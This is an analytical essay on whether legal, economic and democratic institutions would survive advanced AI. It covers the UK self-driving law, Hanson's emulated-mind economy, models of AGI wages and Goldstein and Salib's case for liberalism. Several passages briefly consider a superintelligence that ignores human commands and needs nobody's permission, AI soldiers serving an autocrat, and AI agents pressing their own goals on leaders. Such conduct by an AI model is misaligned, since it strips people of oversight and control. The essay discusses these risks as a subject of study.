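Lawyers had a similar argument when the internet arrived. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, the American judge Frank Easterbrook (1996) recalled that a former dean of the University of Chicago's law school had been proud that it offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Courts decide many cases about selling, racing and insuring horses, and about people kicked by them. Easterbrook argued that students who want to understand those cases should study contracts, property and injury law, because a course on horse cases would be shallow and would miss the principles that unite them with other cases. He thought the same of a law of cyberspace. He also doubted that lawmakers could design good special rules for a fast-changing technology that they understood poorly.

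The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that cyberspace could teach lawyers something general about how rules work. Law regulates behaviour, but so do social norms, prices and what he called architecture, the way the physical or digital world is built. For example, many places forbid shops to sell pornography to children, and the rule works partly because a child cannot easily pass for an adult in person. On the internet of the 1990s, sellers could not see buyers, so the same rule was much less effective. The network's designers could restore some of its effect by adding a way to prove one's age, though adults might lose some privacy.

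Lessig's term "architecture" covers many of the conditions that a principle relies on without mentioning them. His reply is compatible with Easterbrook's advice to study general principles, but adds that the principle against selling pornography to children can remain sound after the fact that made it enforceable disappears. The history of the road fits both views. The Solicitor General was right in 1896 that carriage law would cover most of what motorists did. But carriage law had relied on vehicles being slow enough for people to see them coming and get out of the way, and the car removed that protection.

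### When the driver is a machine

These precedents may not apply to a singularity, because in every case so far people drove the vehicles, made the laws and sat on the juries. Cardozo could understand why a wooden wheel broke. Parliament could wait thirty-one years to free light vehicles from the 1865 rules because engineers improved them at a human pace. A motorist with a fast car was still about as clever and as vulnerable as anyone else, so Hart's approximate equality held. Unlike the car, which increased people's physical power, a singularity would create minds more powerful than theirs.

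Automated vehicles test part of this objection, because they replace the driver. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it in order to step in immediately. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously safely and "legally", which means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government must write its safety principles so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

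Lawmakers kept the traffic rules and changed how they apply. An automated car commits an infraction if it does something that would be an offence had a person been in control. Since a court has no driver's intentions to examine, the Act assumes that nothing can be proved about this hypothetical driver's state of mind. Most offences that depend on intention therefore don't apply to automated cars, but speed limits and red lights still do.

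Punishment required a larger change, because fining a car has no effect. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, with a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. The company is responsible for keeping the vehicle up to standard. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation of a vehicle that commits an infraction, and can fine a company that breaks the regulatory requirements. A person in the driving seat who could take control but has not done so is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. That immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and allows enough time to do so, although the car must still cope safely if nobody responds.

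Holding a company responsible also deals with the difficulty of punishing one copy among many, since thousands of automated cars may run the same software. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that the American company Waymo recalled 3,900 cars in June 2026 because a fault could send them into closed construction zones on motorways. Three of its cars drove into such a zone on 5 November, and California's regulator then banned the company's vehicles from the state's motorways. A fleet of identical drivers repeats its mistakes, as a jury of identical minds would. But if a regulator can act against the whole fleet, identical software becomes an advantage, because one effective correction fixes every car.

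The British system is still incomplete. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a law firm's July summary, reports that the part of the Act on permits for automated taxis and buses came into force, with a few exceptions, on 15 May 2026. Rules on advertising cars as "self-driving" follow in January 2027. The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the main scheme until its statement of safety principles takes effect, and it published only a draft in June. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*.

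Britain has written a law for machine drivers but has barely begun to use it. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September without using the new permits. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that London's transport authority had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the whole journey. At that time no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. In November the cars still had safety drivers, and Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses* reports that the city's mayor wanted a cap on the number of robotaxis.

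Transport regulators have already had to decide how to judge a self-driving car whose reasoning they may not be able to follow. The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed ten principles, mostly about behaviour that an examiner can observe, such as anticipating hazards and acting in ways other road users understand. It did not explicitly require that a vehicle's decisions be explainable, because the department preferred to deal with that elsewhere. Examiners have always tested human drivers by observing their behaviour too, since they cannot inspect a driver's brain.

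Judging by results works on the road because there is so much driving to measure. The department cites Waymo's research covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, which found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. Even so, it rejected a numerical safety target, partly because British trials would be too small to show whether a vehicle had met it. Deaths are rarer than serious injuries, so measuring them takes even more driving. If human drivers killed one person every 200 million miles, a fleet would have to cover about 600 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95 percent confident that it was safer. Governments can't use this method for decisions they make only once, such as handing over control of an army, because there are no earlier attempts to count.

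The standard also depends on people continuing to drive, because that is how examiners know what a careful and competent human driver does. If nearly everyone stopped, regulators could keep using old records, but these would describe driving conditions that no longer existed. Some respondents to an earlier consultation already thought the human standard was too low for machines. Industry representatives replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard.

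Automated vehicles answer the objection only for driving. People still write the rules, own the companies and decide whether a fleet may operate. The cars are better than most people at a narrow task, and they have no plans of their own that a traffic rule could obstruct. The Act lets a police officer direct an automated car to stop by sending a signal that its equipment could reasonably be expected to receive and react to. The officer can expect the car to stop because engineers built it to respond, and because their company would lose its authorisation if it did not. The officer would have neither reason to expect compliance from a superintelligence that designed its own successors and needed nobody's permission to operate.

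## Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy of copied minds

In 1998 Robin Hanson told Vinge that he saw no point past which the future would be entirely unforeseeable. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) tried to prove this by example, describing an economy of emulated human brains, or "ems". To make an em, engineers would scan a particular person's brain closely enough to record its cells and connections, then run a computer model of them that thinks and behaves like that person. Anyone with spare hardware could copy the model or run it faster. Hanson expects ems to arrive within about a century and to take over most jobs. He works out the consequences for wages, cities, law, religion and swearing at work, which makes the book the most detailed attempt to apply ordinary social science across a singularity.

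### Changing one thing

Hanson makes one new assumption, that emulating minds is cheap, and applies standard physics, economics and sociology to that world. He then combines the results into one consistent scenario. When he can't determine a quantity's value, he picks the most likely or the simplest one. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

In a passage that Econlib reproduces, Hanson says he wants to forecast what will probably happen if nobody makes a special effort to avoid it. Governments could therefore prevent the outcome he predicts even if his reasoning is sound. For example, a worldwide limit on copying minds would keep wages up, but Hanson thinks it would need strong surveillance that governments would find hard to manage.

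He also assumes that people will still understand brains too poorly to redesign them, so engineers could make small tweaks to an em but could not turn it into a different kind of mind. In Vinge's terms, ems are weakly superhuman, since they may think a thousand times faster than people but in the same way. Because ems would still think like people, Hanson can apply evidence about human workers and families to them.

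### Wages and the cost of a copy

Automation has mostly raised wages so far. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson explains that machines hurt the people whose tasks they take over but make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands and raised the pay of machinists and designers. Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, adds that new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines have replaced old ones. Ems would differ from earlier machines because they could do nearly every task about as well as people, including the new ones.

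The supply of workers would then set the wage. Suppose an em costs 1 dollar an hour to run and employers pay 20. Each new copy earns its maker 19 dollars an hour, so people keep making copies, and the wage falls until another copy is barely profitable. Thomas Malthus similarly explained the poverty of farming societies by arguing that population grew until incomes barely covered subsistence. Hanson expects almost all wages to settle within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, or below about 4 dollars an hour in this example. He thinks this would happen by the time a thousand scanned people were competing for jobs and a thousand useful tweaks were available. Human beings could not live on these wages, but ems would be poor without being hungry or ill, and might work twelve hours of each subjective day.

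Many people find this hard to reconcile with comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo set out in 1817. Suppose a machine can make 100 meals or mend 20 coats in an hour, while a person can make 10 meals or mend one coat. The machine is better at both, but its owner gives up 5 meals for each coat it mends, while the person gives up 10. If they trade at 7 meals a coat, the person can work for an hour, make 10 meals, swap 7 for a mended coat and keep 3. Without trade, the same hour would have produced only the mended coat. The owner gains too, receiving 7 meals for machine time that would have made only 5. With a fixed stock of machines, an hour a machine spends on one task can't be spent on another, so both sides can gain from trade however good the machines are.

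The theorem doesn't determine how large the person's income will be. While machines are scarce, one that makes 100 meals an hour might rent for 100 dollars an hour. Ignoring ingredients, a meal then sells for 1 dollar, and a person who makes 10 meals an hour earns 10 dollars. If people then build more machines until the rent falls to 1 dollar an hour, a meal sells for 1 cent and the person earns 10 cents an hour. Nobody will pay the person more, because a machine can do the same work in a tenth of an hour, which rents for 10 cents.

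Ten cents still buys ten meals, so a person who needed only food would be no worse off. But people also need somewhere to live, and the machines need space and power too. If a plot large enough for a small house could earn 2 dollars a day as a site for computers, a person earning ten cents an hour would have to work twenty hours a day to match that rent. The person would still be better off trading than not trading, but could not earn enough to live on.

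This happened to working horses in England. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, their number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after railways had taken over long-distance haulage, and fell below two million by 1924. Clark wrote in 2008 that all of them could have kept their jobs at some wage, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed".

The fall was steeper in the United States, where the number of horses and mules on farms dropped from almost 26 million in 1920 to under 3.4 million in 1958 (Csorba, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, 1959). A study in the South found that tractors cut the operating expenses of some tasks by up to half. Horses and mules remained useful on small cotton and tobacco farms whose owners could not afford a tractor. But about two-thirds of the farms that still used them in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days. Nearly half of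 the horses and mules that left farms that year were made into animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

Hanson's optimism about humans depends on their ability to own land and shares, which horses lacked when tractors replaced them. He expects the wealth of people who own real estate, or businesses that build or supply machines, to grow about as fast as the economy, and he thinks a small part of that wealth would keep humans in comfort. Someone who owned nothing would need charity or public support.

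### The same result without emulations

Economists have since reached similar conclusions about AI in general. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as knowing how to do all useful work with computing power. In the model, each skill earns at most the price of the computing power that would replace it in the long run. The cook in the example above fits this rule, earning a tenth of the machine's rent for a tenth of its output.

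Labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero. If *H* is all human work, measured by the computing power needed to replicate it, and *Q* is the computing power of the machines, labour's share can be no more than

*H / (Q + H).*

The limit is one half when *Q* equals *H* and 1 percent when *Q* is 99 times *H*. Restrepo cites an estimate that *Q* could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, whereas replicating every living person's brain would take at most about 10^28. The limit may be far off, since he puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, praise the model's rigour and note that its striking predictions concern a world with abundant computing power.

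Some people would keep their jobs. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work entirely to humans. He suggests that policing and national security are bottlenecks and that judging cases may be supplementary, so a society might automate its police and keep human judges. Fortune (2026) took the finding to mean that most jobs aren't important enough to replace. In the model, however, owners leave such work to people only while people do it for less than the computing power would cost.

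Restrepo also argues that total wages could not fall below their pre-AGI level, though some people's wages could. If the total did fall, a representative group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce as much as they used to. He admits that this argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, since the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He answers that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, wages and rents combined would still rise. That would help landowners but not people who rent land.

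Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay from 2025, gives these scarce resources more weight. The author uses a standard formula for output *Y*, where *A* is technology, *L* labour, *K* capital and *W* land:

*Y = A L^a K^b W^c, with a + b + c = 1.*

In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is proportional to *A L^(a−1) K^b W^c*. Suppose *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1, and AI multiplies the labour supply by 100. If nothing else changes, the wage falls by 84 percent. If people also build 100 times as much capital, it falls by 37 percent, because the amount of land has not changed. Technology would then have to improve by almost 60 percent to restore the original wage.

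The author thinks technology could keep wages up for years, but not forever, because innovation must eventually reach physical limits. The essay puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. The formula supports the prediction that wages will eventually fall, but the dates are guesses.

In May 2026 Econlib published a more hopeful argument, that computing power will stay too scarce to replace people everywhere. The writer compares the 48-nanometre spacing of transistor gates on current chips with the 0.34-nanometre width of a carbon atom, and concludes that density can improve only about 140-fold. But 140 is the ratio of the lengths, and the number of transistors that fit on a flat chip grows with the square of that ratio, about 20,000. The writer argues more convincingly that computers will always need land, capital and electricity.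 But people need land and energy too, so the scarcity that keeps the price of computing, and therefore human wages, from falling would also raise the cost of living.

### An economy that doubles in weeks

Faster growth follows from the same assumption as low wages. Factories can multiply machines quickly today, but each new worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. If factories could make workers too, that limit would disappear. In his 2008 article, Hanson estimates that this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate. He adds that the cost of computing, which would determine the cost of these workers, has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and that computers improve faster when more people use and study them. His argument depends little on ems thinking quickly.

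Hanson bases his estimate of the size of the increase on history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Nobody measured output for most of that time, so the economist Brad De Long had inferred it from population by assuming that people lived near subsistence. Hanson substituted newer estimates of prehistoric population and found that three eras of steady growth fitted the series well.

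| Era | Time for output to double | Became dominant | Doublings during the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 (predicted) | more than 9.2 |

To join two eras with outputs *x* and *y*, he used the formula

*C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).*

A large *a* gives a sudden switch to the faster era, and an *a* near zero gives a slow one. The best-fitting value was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industry in turn improved farming.

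Each era doubled output roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If the next change were of similar size, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate", but the precision depends on how he joined the eras. He also tried adding four exponential curves, which fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. That version gives a next doubling time between less than three weeks and four years. His preferred model also implies that output should have been doubling about every twelve and a half years by 2020. The world economy has grown by about 3 to 4 percent a year since he wrote, which means doubling in around twenty years. In the December 2000 version of the paper, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century.

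Even the slower growth rates in these forecasts would disrupt institutions that run on fixed schedules. If output doubled every month, the economy would grow about 280 trillion-fold between two elections four years apart. Hanson expects the whole em era to last only a year or two, less than one presidential term. He also predicts that fast machine minds in positions of authority would displace slow human committees and regulators. The principle of regular elections could survive among ems who voted on a faster schedule, but human voters could not keep up with them.

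### Clans, cities and courts

Hanson calls all the copies of one original person a clan. An employer who can copy the best worker has little reason to hire the tenth best, so under ordinary competition about a thousand clans would earn most wages. Because people already trust their relatives, especially an identical twin, Hanson infers that copies would trust their clans even more. Each clan would act as a unit when raising money, negotiating over labour and taking part in politics.

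Clans would also be units of legal liability, which would settle who owes the debts of a mind that has copied itself. A court could hold the whole clan to a contract without deciding which copy signed it, much as Britain holds one company responsible for a fleet of identical self-driving cars. But Hanson expects nepotism to be worse within clans than within human families, and bad enough to make expert advice less reliable. The principle that no one should judge their own case would matter more among ems than it does now, because a judge from the defendant's clan would come close to doing so.

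Cities would survive because, as today, people and firms would gain from being near each other. A person reacts in roughly a tenth of a second, so an em running a thousand times faster reacts in a ten-thousandth. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time. A signal has to go both ways, so two such ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their hardware is within 15 kilometres. Since ems would not need to travel to meet, congestion would no longer limit a city's size, and most ems would live in a few very dense cities. Hanson also expects firms to grow larger, and to be better managed because competition would quickly eliminate the badly run ones.

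Courts might even work better. An em's stored copies could help show what it knew and intended when it acted. The police could make a "spur", a copy that exists only for a short task, have it search private records and report any crime it found, and then end it. Two ems in a dispute could also each put a spur into a sealed "safe", where one spur would show the other its secret evidence and only a yes or no would come out. Each party would learn whether the evidence would have convinced it, without learning the secret. A human with no copy to send would have to trust someone else's judgment of the evidence.

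### Black boxes

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this way of forecasting for much of 2008, on the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models contained "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", only cheaper and more numerous. He wanted to look inside the boxes and consider brains that were bigger, faster or redesigned. He argued that a theory that only counts minds would miss the most important change, because ten thousand researchers cannot do in a year what a hundred could do in a century, and four chimpanzees together cannot match one human.

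Hanson replied the next day in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* He wrote that every model leaves things out, and that the more common complaint about economists' agents is that they are not human enough. By default, economists assume agents who are selfish, live forever, know everything and make no mistakes. To a first approximation, he wrote, economists can't tell whether such agents are people or AIs. He also rejected Yudkowsky's claim that an economy of truly selfish beings would collapse or need vastly more policing. He thought it would need somewhat more policing but otherwise do well.

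This is an economic version of Kant's nation of devils, and it too depends on enforcement. Hanson lists among the usual assumptions that agents "perfectly enforce every deal". Selfish ems of similar strength could probably enforce their agreements well enough. But if one agent became much stronger than all the others together, nobody could make it pay its debts, and its strength would matter more than its inhuman mind. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated that possibility in a live rematch on whether the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control far more of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, and says that this probably proves little.

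Hanson predicted that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when ems arrived. But nobody has emulated a human brain yet, and AI systems that weren't copied from a brain already write much of the code at the leading AI companies. This does little to weaken his forecasts of wages and growth, which depend only on minds being capable and cheap to copy, but his forecasts about clans, religion and friendship depend on minds working like ours.

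Some reviewers doubted the social forecasts even for ems. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), pointed out that Hanson reasons from how people typically behave, although employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen sample. Caplan expected employers to choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life, and concluded that most of the book's social details would be roughly the opposite of what Hanson predicts. In another post for Econlib (2016), he called it silly to discuss the love lives and religion of such beings.

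Hanson answers in the book that minds are too complex for anyone to remove a major human capacity cleanly. Tweaks might weaken an em's interest in art, sex or parenting, but the features that support social life would be among the last to disappear. He also notes that highly productive people today tend to be married and religious, so selecting for productivity would favour those traits. This second argument is weaker. Married people may be more successful because success attracts partners or a spouse helps at home, and neither would give an employer a reason to choose a married em. Hanson and Caplan hardly differ on working habits, since Hanson's ems are workaholics too.

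### The savings of slow people

If human wages disappear, people's survival depends on whether ems respect their property. Hanson compares future humans to today's retirees, whom workers seldom kill or rob. In 2008 he also argued that people go to war with separate nations, not with the tall or the left-handed, so machines well integrated into the human economy would be unlikely to exterminate us. A reader of his blog objected that Hanson assumed machines able to modify themselves would keep the property rights inherited from their human creators.

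The comparison with retirees is imperfect, because retirees vote, and most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, while no em would expect to become a biological human. But ems would also retire. Hanson thinks their minds would grow inflexible after a few subjective centuries, and they could then live cheaply at slow speeds on their savings. A law that let workers seize the property of slow, unproductive humans would threaten those savings too, so ems would have a selfish reason to protect human property unless they could easily write a law that applied only to humans.

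The owners' position would still become less secure over time. Hanson expects a typical em to run at a thousand times human speed, so savings that had to last a person thirty years would have to survive thirty thousand years as ems experience them. He accepts that the instability of em civilisation would limit how long anyone living at a slow speed could expect to survive.

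## The proposal to keep liberal democracy for the far future

Hanson's human owners would depend on a political system that kept protecting their property. Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, think the familiar combination of markets and democracy could do this and much more. *Liberalism Forever* replies to longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future and often believe that only a narrow path leads to a good one. If a small mistake could be permanent, drastic measures may look justified. Goldstein and Salib think longtermists have paid too little attention to institutions that correct a society's course.

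Goldstein and Salib use a method similar to the one Hart used for law. They take three standard arguments for markets and five for democracy, identify the assumptions behind each, and ask whether those assumptions would still hold. They ask which institutions are most likely to produce better outcomes, and leave open which final state of the world would be best because reasonable people disagree about that. The society they imagine could include humans and digital minds on countless planets, with a loose federation at the top and an economy whose goods and services we wouldn't recognise. It would still be liberal if markets allocated its resources and it governed itself democratically.

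### Markets and their failures

The economist Friedrich Hayek based his case for markets on dispersed knowledge. A planner who wants to allocate steel needs to know what thousands of firms could do with it, and much of that is knowledge people could not write down. When steel becomes scarce, its price rises and every buyer economises, even those who don't know why it is scarce.

Goldstein and Salib accept that AI could combine far more information than any Soviet planner. They doubt that it could obtain the information without a market, because people reveal what they want by choosing among real products at real prices. Hayek made this argument and later a stronger one, that some of this information does not exist until someone faces a price and makes a choice. The first argument looks vulnerable, because an AI that had observed a person for years might predict their purchases well enough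 for a planner to use the predictions instead of prices. The second is less vulnerable, but it matters most for new products, where past behaviour is a poor guide.

The next argument for markets is that they allocate goods efficiently. The first theorem of welfare economics states that, under certain conditions, competitive markets reach a Pareto efficient outcome, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The second states that markets can reach any such outcome after the right redistribution of wealth. Goldstein and Salib infer that where the conditions hold, even a perfect AI planner could not make everyone better off than the market does.

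The philosopher Toby Ord objects that the first theorem guarantees very little. An outcome that is wonderful for one person and miserable for eight billion can be Pareto efficient, because any help for the billions would make that one person worse off. The second theorem allows for a much better result, but the redistribution may account for most of the improvement. Goldstein agrees that transfers are essential, and *Liberalism Forever* includes them in its defence of markets.

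The theorem assumes lump-sum transfers, which do not depend on anything the payer does. Most real taxes depend on what people earn, own or buy, so they change behaviour. A larger problem is that someone needs both the power and the motive to make the rich pay, and the market supplies neither. In an interview, Goldstein and Salib called inequality a comparatively boring problem because taxes and transfers are a known solution. That solution is available only while a government wants to use it, so their case for markets depends on their case for democracy.

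The theorems also do not apply when a few sellers dominate a market, when a deal harms people who are not part of it, when bargaining costs too much, or when buyers and sellers ignore the distant future. Goldstein and Salib ask whether each of these problems would get worse.

Market concentration might be a problem if the first country or company to reach the resources of space kept them all. Goldstein and Salib reply that John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the world today. An owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes, and trade tends to move the resource to whoever can use it best. They oppose common ownership of space because it would weaken the incentive to develop it. They also oppose very small holdings, because any one owner could then hold up a large project.

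Their reply is stronger against economic advantages than against force. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, estimate that a first mover who filled the useful orbits and took the best sites on the Moon could raise a rival's costs by about 5 to 7 percent on a trillion-dollar project. That would slow a competitor without stopping it. But the first mover could also try to shoot down rivals' rockets as they left the ground, for roughly 150 to 390 billion dollars, or up to 1.6 trillion over twenty years. Substitutes and trade would not protect rivals from such an attack. Standard Oil's competitors could rely on a government strong enough to break the company up, but a first mover's rivals in space might not have one.

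Goldstein and Salib expect the second and third failures to shrink, based on an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a factory's smoke does 100 dollars of damage to its neighbours, and a filter costs 60. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the owner buys the filter. If the owner has a right to pollute, the neighbours gain by paying the owner between 60 and 100 dollars to install it. The air ends up clean in both cases, although different people pay. Such deals often fail today because thousands of neighbours cannot easily negotiate. AI agents could negotiate for them at almost no cost, detect fraud, and check that everyone kept the agreement.

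Easier bargaining also makes extortion easier. The factory owner could threaten to produce smoke he has no use for, so that the neighbours pay him not to. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written for the research group Forethought by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of Alice, who does not care about animals but threatens to mistreat them because Bob cares about them. If such threats were common and sometimes carried out, they could destroy much of what people had gained from trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that people with very different values would agree on a stable legal system to prevent this.

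The fourth failure might be milder if people, or digital minds, lived for thousands of years, since they would have a selfish reason to care about the distant future. Goldstein and Salib admit that long-lived investors might prefer private assets, which would do nothing for those not yet born. But they would also live long enough to benefit from faster scientific progress, which everyone can share.

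### What elections are for

Goldstein and Salib concede that one argument for democracy would weaken. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to pick the better of two options, a majority is more reliable than any one voter. With voters who are right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. But if one AI adviser were right 99.9 percent of the time, consulting millions of voters could improve on it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. This comparison applies to factual questions, such as which policy would reduce unemployment, but not to questions of value, such as how much unemployment people should accept in return for lower prices.

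Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed with three colleagues, assumes that leaders want to stay in power, but not that they are kind or that voters are wise. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition, W, is the group whose support is enough to keep that leader in office. In a democracy with ten million voters, W is just over five million and the ratio W/S is just over one half. An autocrat might hold elections with the same ten million voters but need the support of only 1,000 generals and officials, which makes the ratio one in ten thousand.

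Suppose each leader has a billion dollars to spend. The autocrat can give each supporter a million dollars. The elected leader could give each supporter only about 200 dollars, so if the same money would buy roads and hospitals worth 500 dollars to every resident, the leader wins more votes by funding those. The ratio also affects loyalty. A supporter who deserts the autocrat for a rival has only a small chance of a place in the next coalition, because the rival has ten million people to choose from, so the autocrat can keep supporters with smaller payments. But the ratio alone does not identify a democracy. A king chosen by 1,000 nobles needs 501 of them, which is also just over half, and he can easily buy the support of 501 people.

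Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for this incentive to disappear in a larger and richer society. If anything, a larger electorate should strengthen it, since handouts must be divided among more people while a scientific discovery can benefit everyone. But the theory only explains how leaders behave for a given W, and Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that AI officials and soldiers could let an autocrat rule without any human coalition.

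Elections also let voters correct mistakes, even when they cannot tell which policy is best. They only have to notice that things are going badly and vote out the people in charge. Goldstein and Salib expect this to become more valuable, because nobody will know in advance which policies suit unfamiliar conditions, and because a dictator who lived for centuries could keep a bad policy in place for just as long. The argument depends on voters seeing the harm in time and on the harm being reversible. A new government could not, for example, recall a fleet of self-copying spacecraft that left twenty years earlier.

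Goldstein and Salib's last argument is that democracy lets people with different values live together. Elected assemblies can work out compromises, and rights protect minorities. A population of enhanced humans, emulations and AIs of many designs would probably disagree about more than people do now, and more powerful weapons would make conflict more destructive. Goldstein and Salib therefore think compromise would matter more. Compromise would also be harder if some voters could copy themselves.

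### Why the rich would keep their promise

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explained why an elite that controls a state would share power with the poor. Their model depends on a problem of trust. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, and the poor receive 45 and the rich 55. The poor can revolt in one year out of five. A revolt would permanently reduce output by 40 percent, but the poor would receive all of the remaining 60, which is 15 more a year than before.

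In a dangerous year the rich would pay the poor 15 not to revolt, and would promise to pay it every year. The poor do not believe the promise, because the rich will have no reason to keep it once the danger has passed. A transfer of 15 in one year out of five averages only 3 a year, so if the poor value every year equally, they revolt. Paying more in the dangerous years would not help, because even if the rich handed over their entire 55 each time, the poor would average only 56.

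| Arrangement | Average income of the poor | Average income of the rich |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 45 | 55 |
| 15 in dangerous years only | 48 | 52 |
| 55 in dangerous years only | 56 | 44 |
| 15 every year, fixed by vote | 60 | 40 |
| Revolt | 60 | 0 |

Giving the poor the vote solves the problem, because a majority can then set the transfer in safe years as well as dangerous ones. If the transfer is 15 every year, the poor gain nothing by revolting, and the rich keep 40 a year and avoid losing everything. The rich could still take back the vote, but only by a coup or with broad consent, so the poor have good reason to trust the arrangement.

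If revolt cannot succeed, the rich have no selfish reason to concede anything. Suppose instead that a revolt succeeds with probability *p*, and that a failed one leaves the poor with nothing. The poor then expect 60*p* a year from revolting, which is more than their present 45 only if *p* is above 75 percent. At 90 percent the rich would have to give up 9 a year to prevent a revolt, but at 70 percent they would not have to give up anything. Better surveillance could therefore remove the pressure for redistribution while a revolt was still likely to succeed.

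Goldstein and Salib think the chance of revolt could just as well rise. They cite Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that technology may put terrible weapons within the reach of ordinary citizens. But this threat would not press the rich to share power widely, as the threat of revolt does in the model. A revolt takes large numbers, so the rich have to satisfy most of the poor, whereas a plague weapon might take five people, whom a government could buy off or arrest without giving anyone else a vote. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that AI agents with goals of their own might demand redistribution from human leaders. The leaders would then have to satisfy the AI agents, and ordinary people would benefit only if the agents wanted the same things.

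In countries that already have elections, the difficulty of a coup matters more than the chance of a revolt, because the rich would have to overthrow the system to stop paying for redistribution. The poor in these countries therefore have some protection that the poor in an autocracy would lack. The strength of that protection depends on whether humans still serve as soldiers and officials, and whether they would refuse to take part in a coup.

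### Marx and the Industrial Revolution

Goldstein and Salib's main historical precedent is Karl Marx's prediction that industrial capitalism would end in crisis and have to give way to a different kind of society. Marx saw real dangers in it, including falling wages and the concentration of wealth and power. Wages are now far higher than in his time, inequality is lower, and more people share political power. Goldstein and Salib argue that he projected the harmful trends forward without allowing for the response to them. Property and contract rights encouraged growth, and elected governments built welfare states. Nobody could have predicted the details, such as a coal miner's descendants working as ultrasound technicians.

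The British record supports much of this, but the improvement came late. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 percent while real wages rose by only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900 wages rose by 123 percent, faster than output per worker. Wages had already begun to catch up when Marx published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867, but anyone who formed a view of capitalism in the 1840s had decades of evidence for pessimism.

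Democracy came later still. Goldstein and Salib describe the early industrial nations as liberal, and Britain did have secure property and a parliament. But Parliament banned trade unions in 1799 and did not lift the ban until 1824. After the Reform Act of 1832, only about one man in five could vote in England and Wales. Acts in 1867 and 1884 raised the share to roughly 60 percent of men, and women gained the vote on the same terms as men only in 1928. Most of the people democracy was supposed to protect could not vote during the worst years. The precedent therefore shows that a partly liberal society can become democratic under pressure, not that an existing democracy managed the transition.

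Welfare states do not fit the story neatly either. Germany introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883, a quarter of a century before Britain passed its first old-age pensions act. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, answered to the emperor, had already outlawed socialist organisations, and hoped that insurance would make workers less interested in socialism. It looks more like a worried elite made a concession than like a contented majority chose reform, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model better than a general faith in liberal institutions. It also suggests that reform happened partly because ignoring ordinary people was dangerous.

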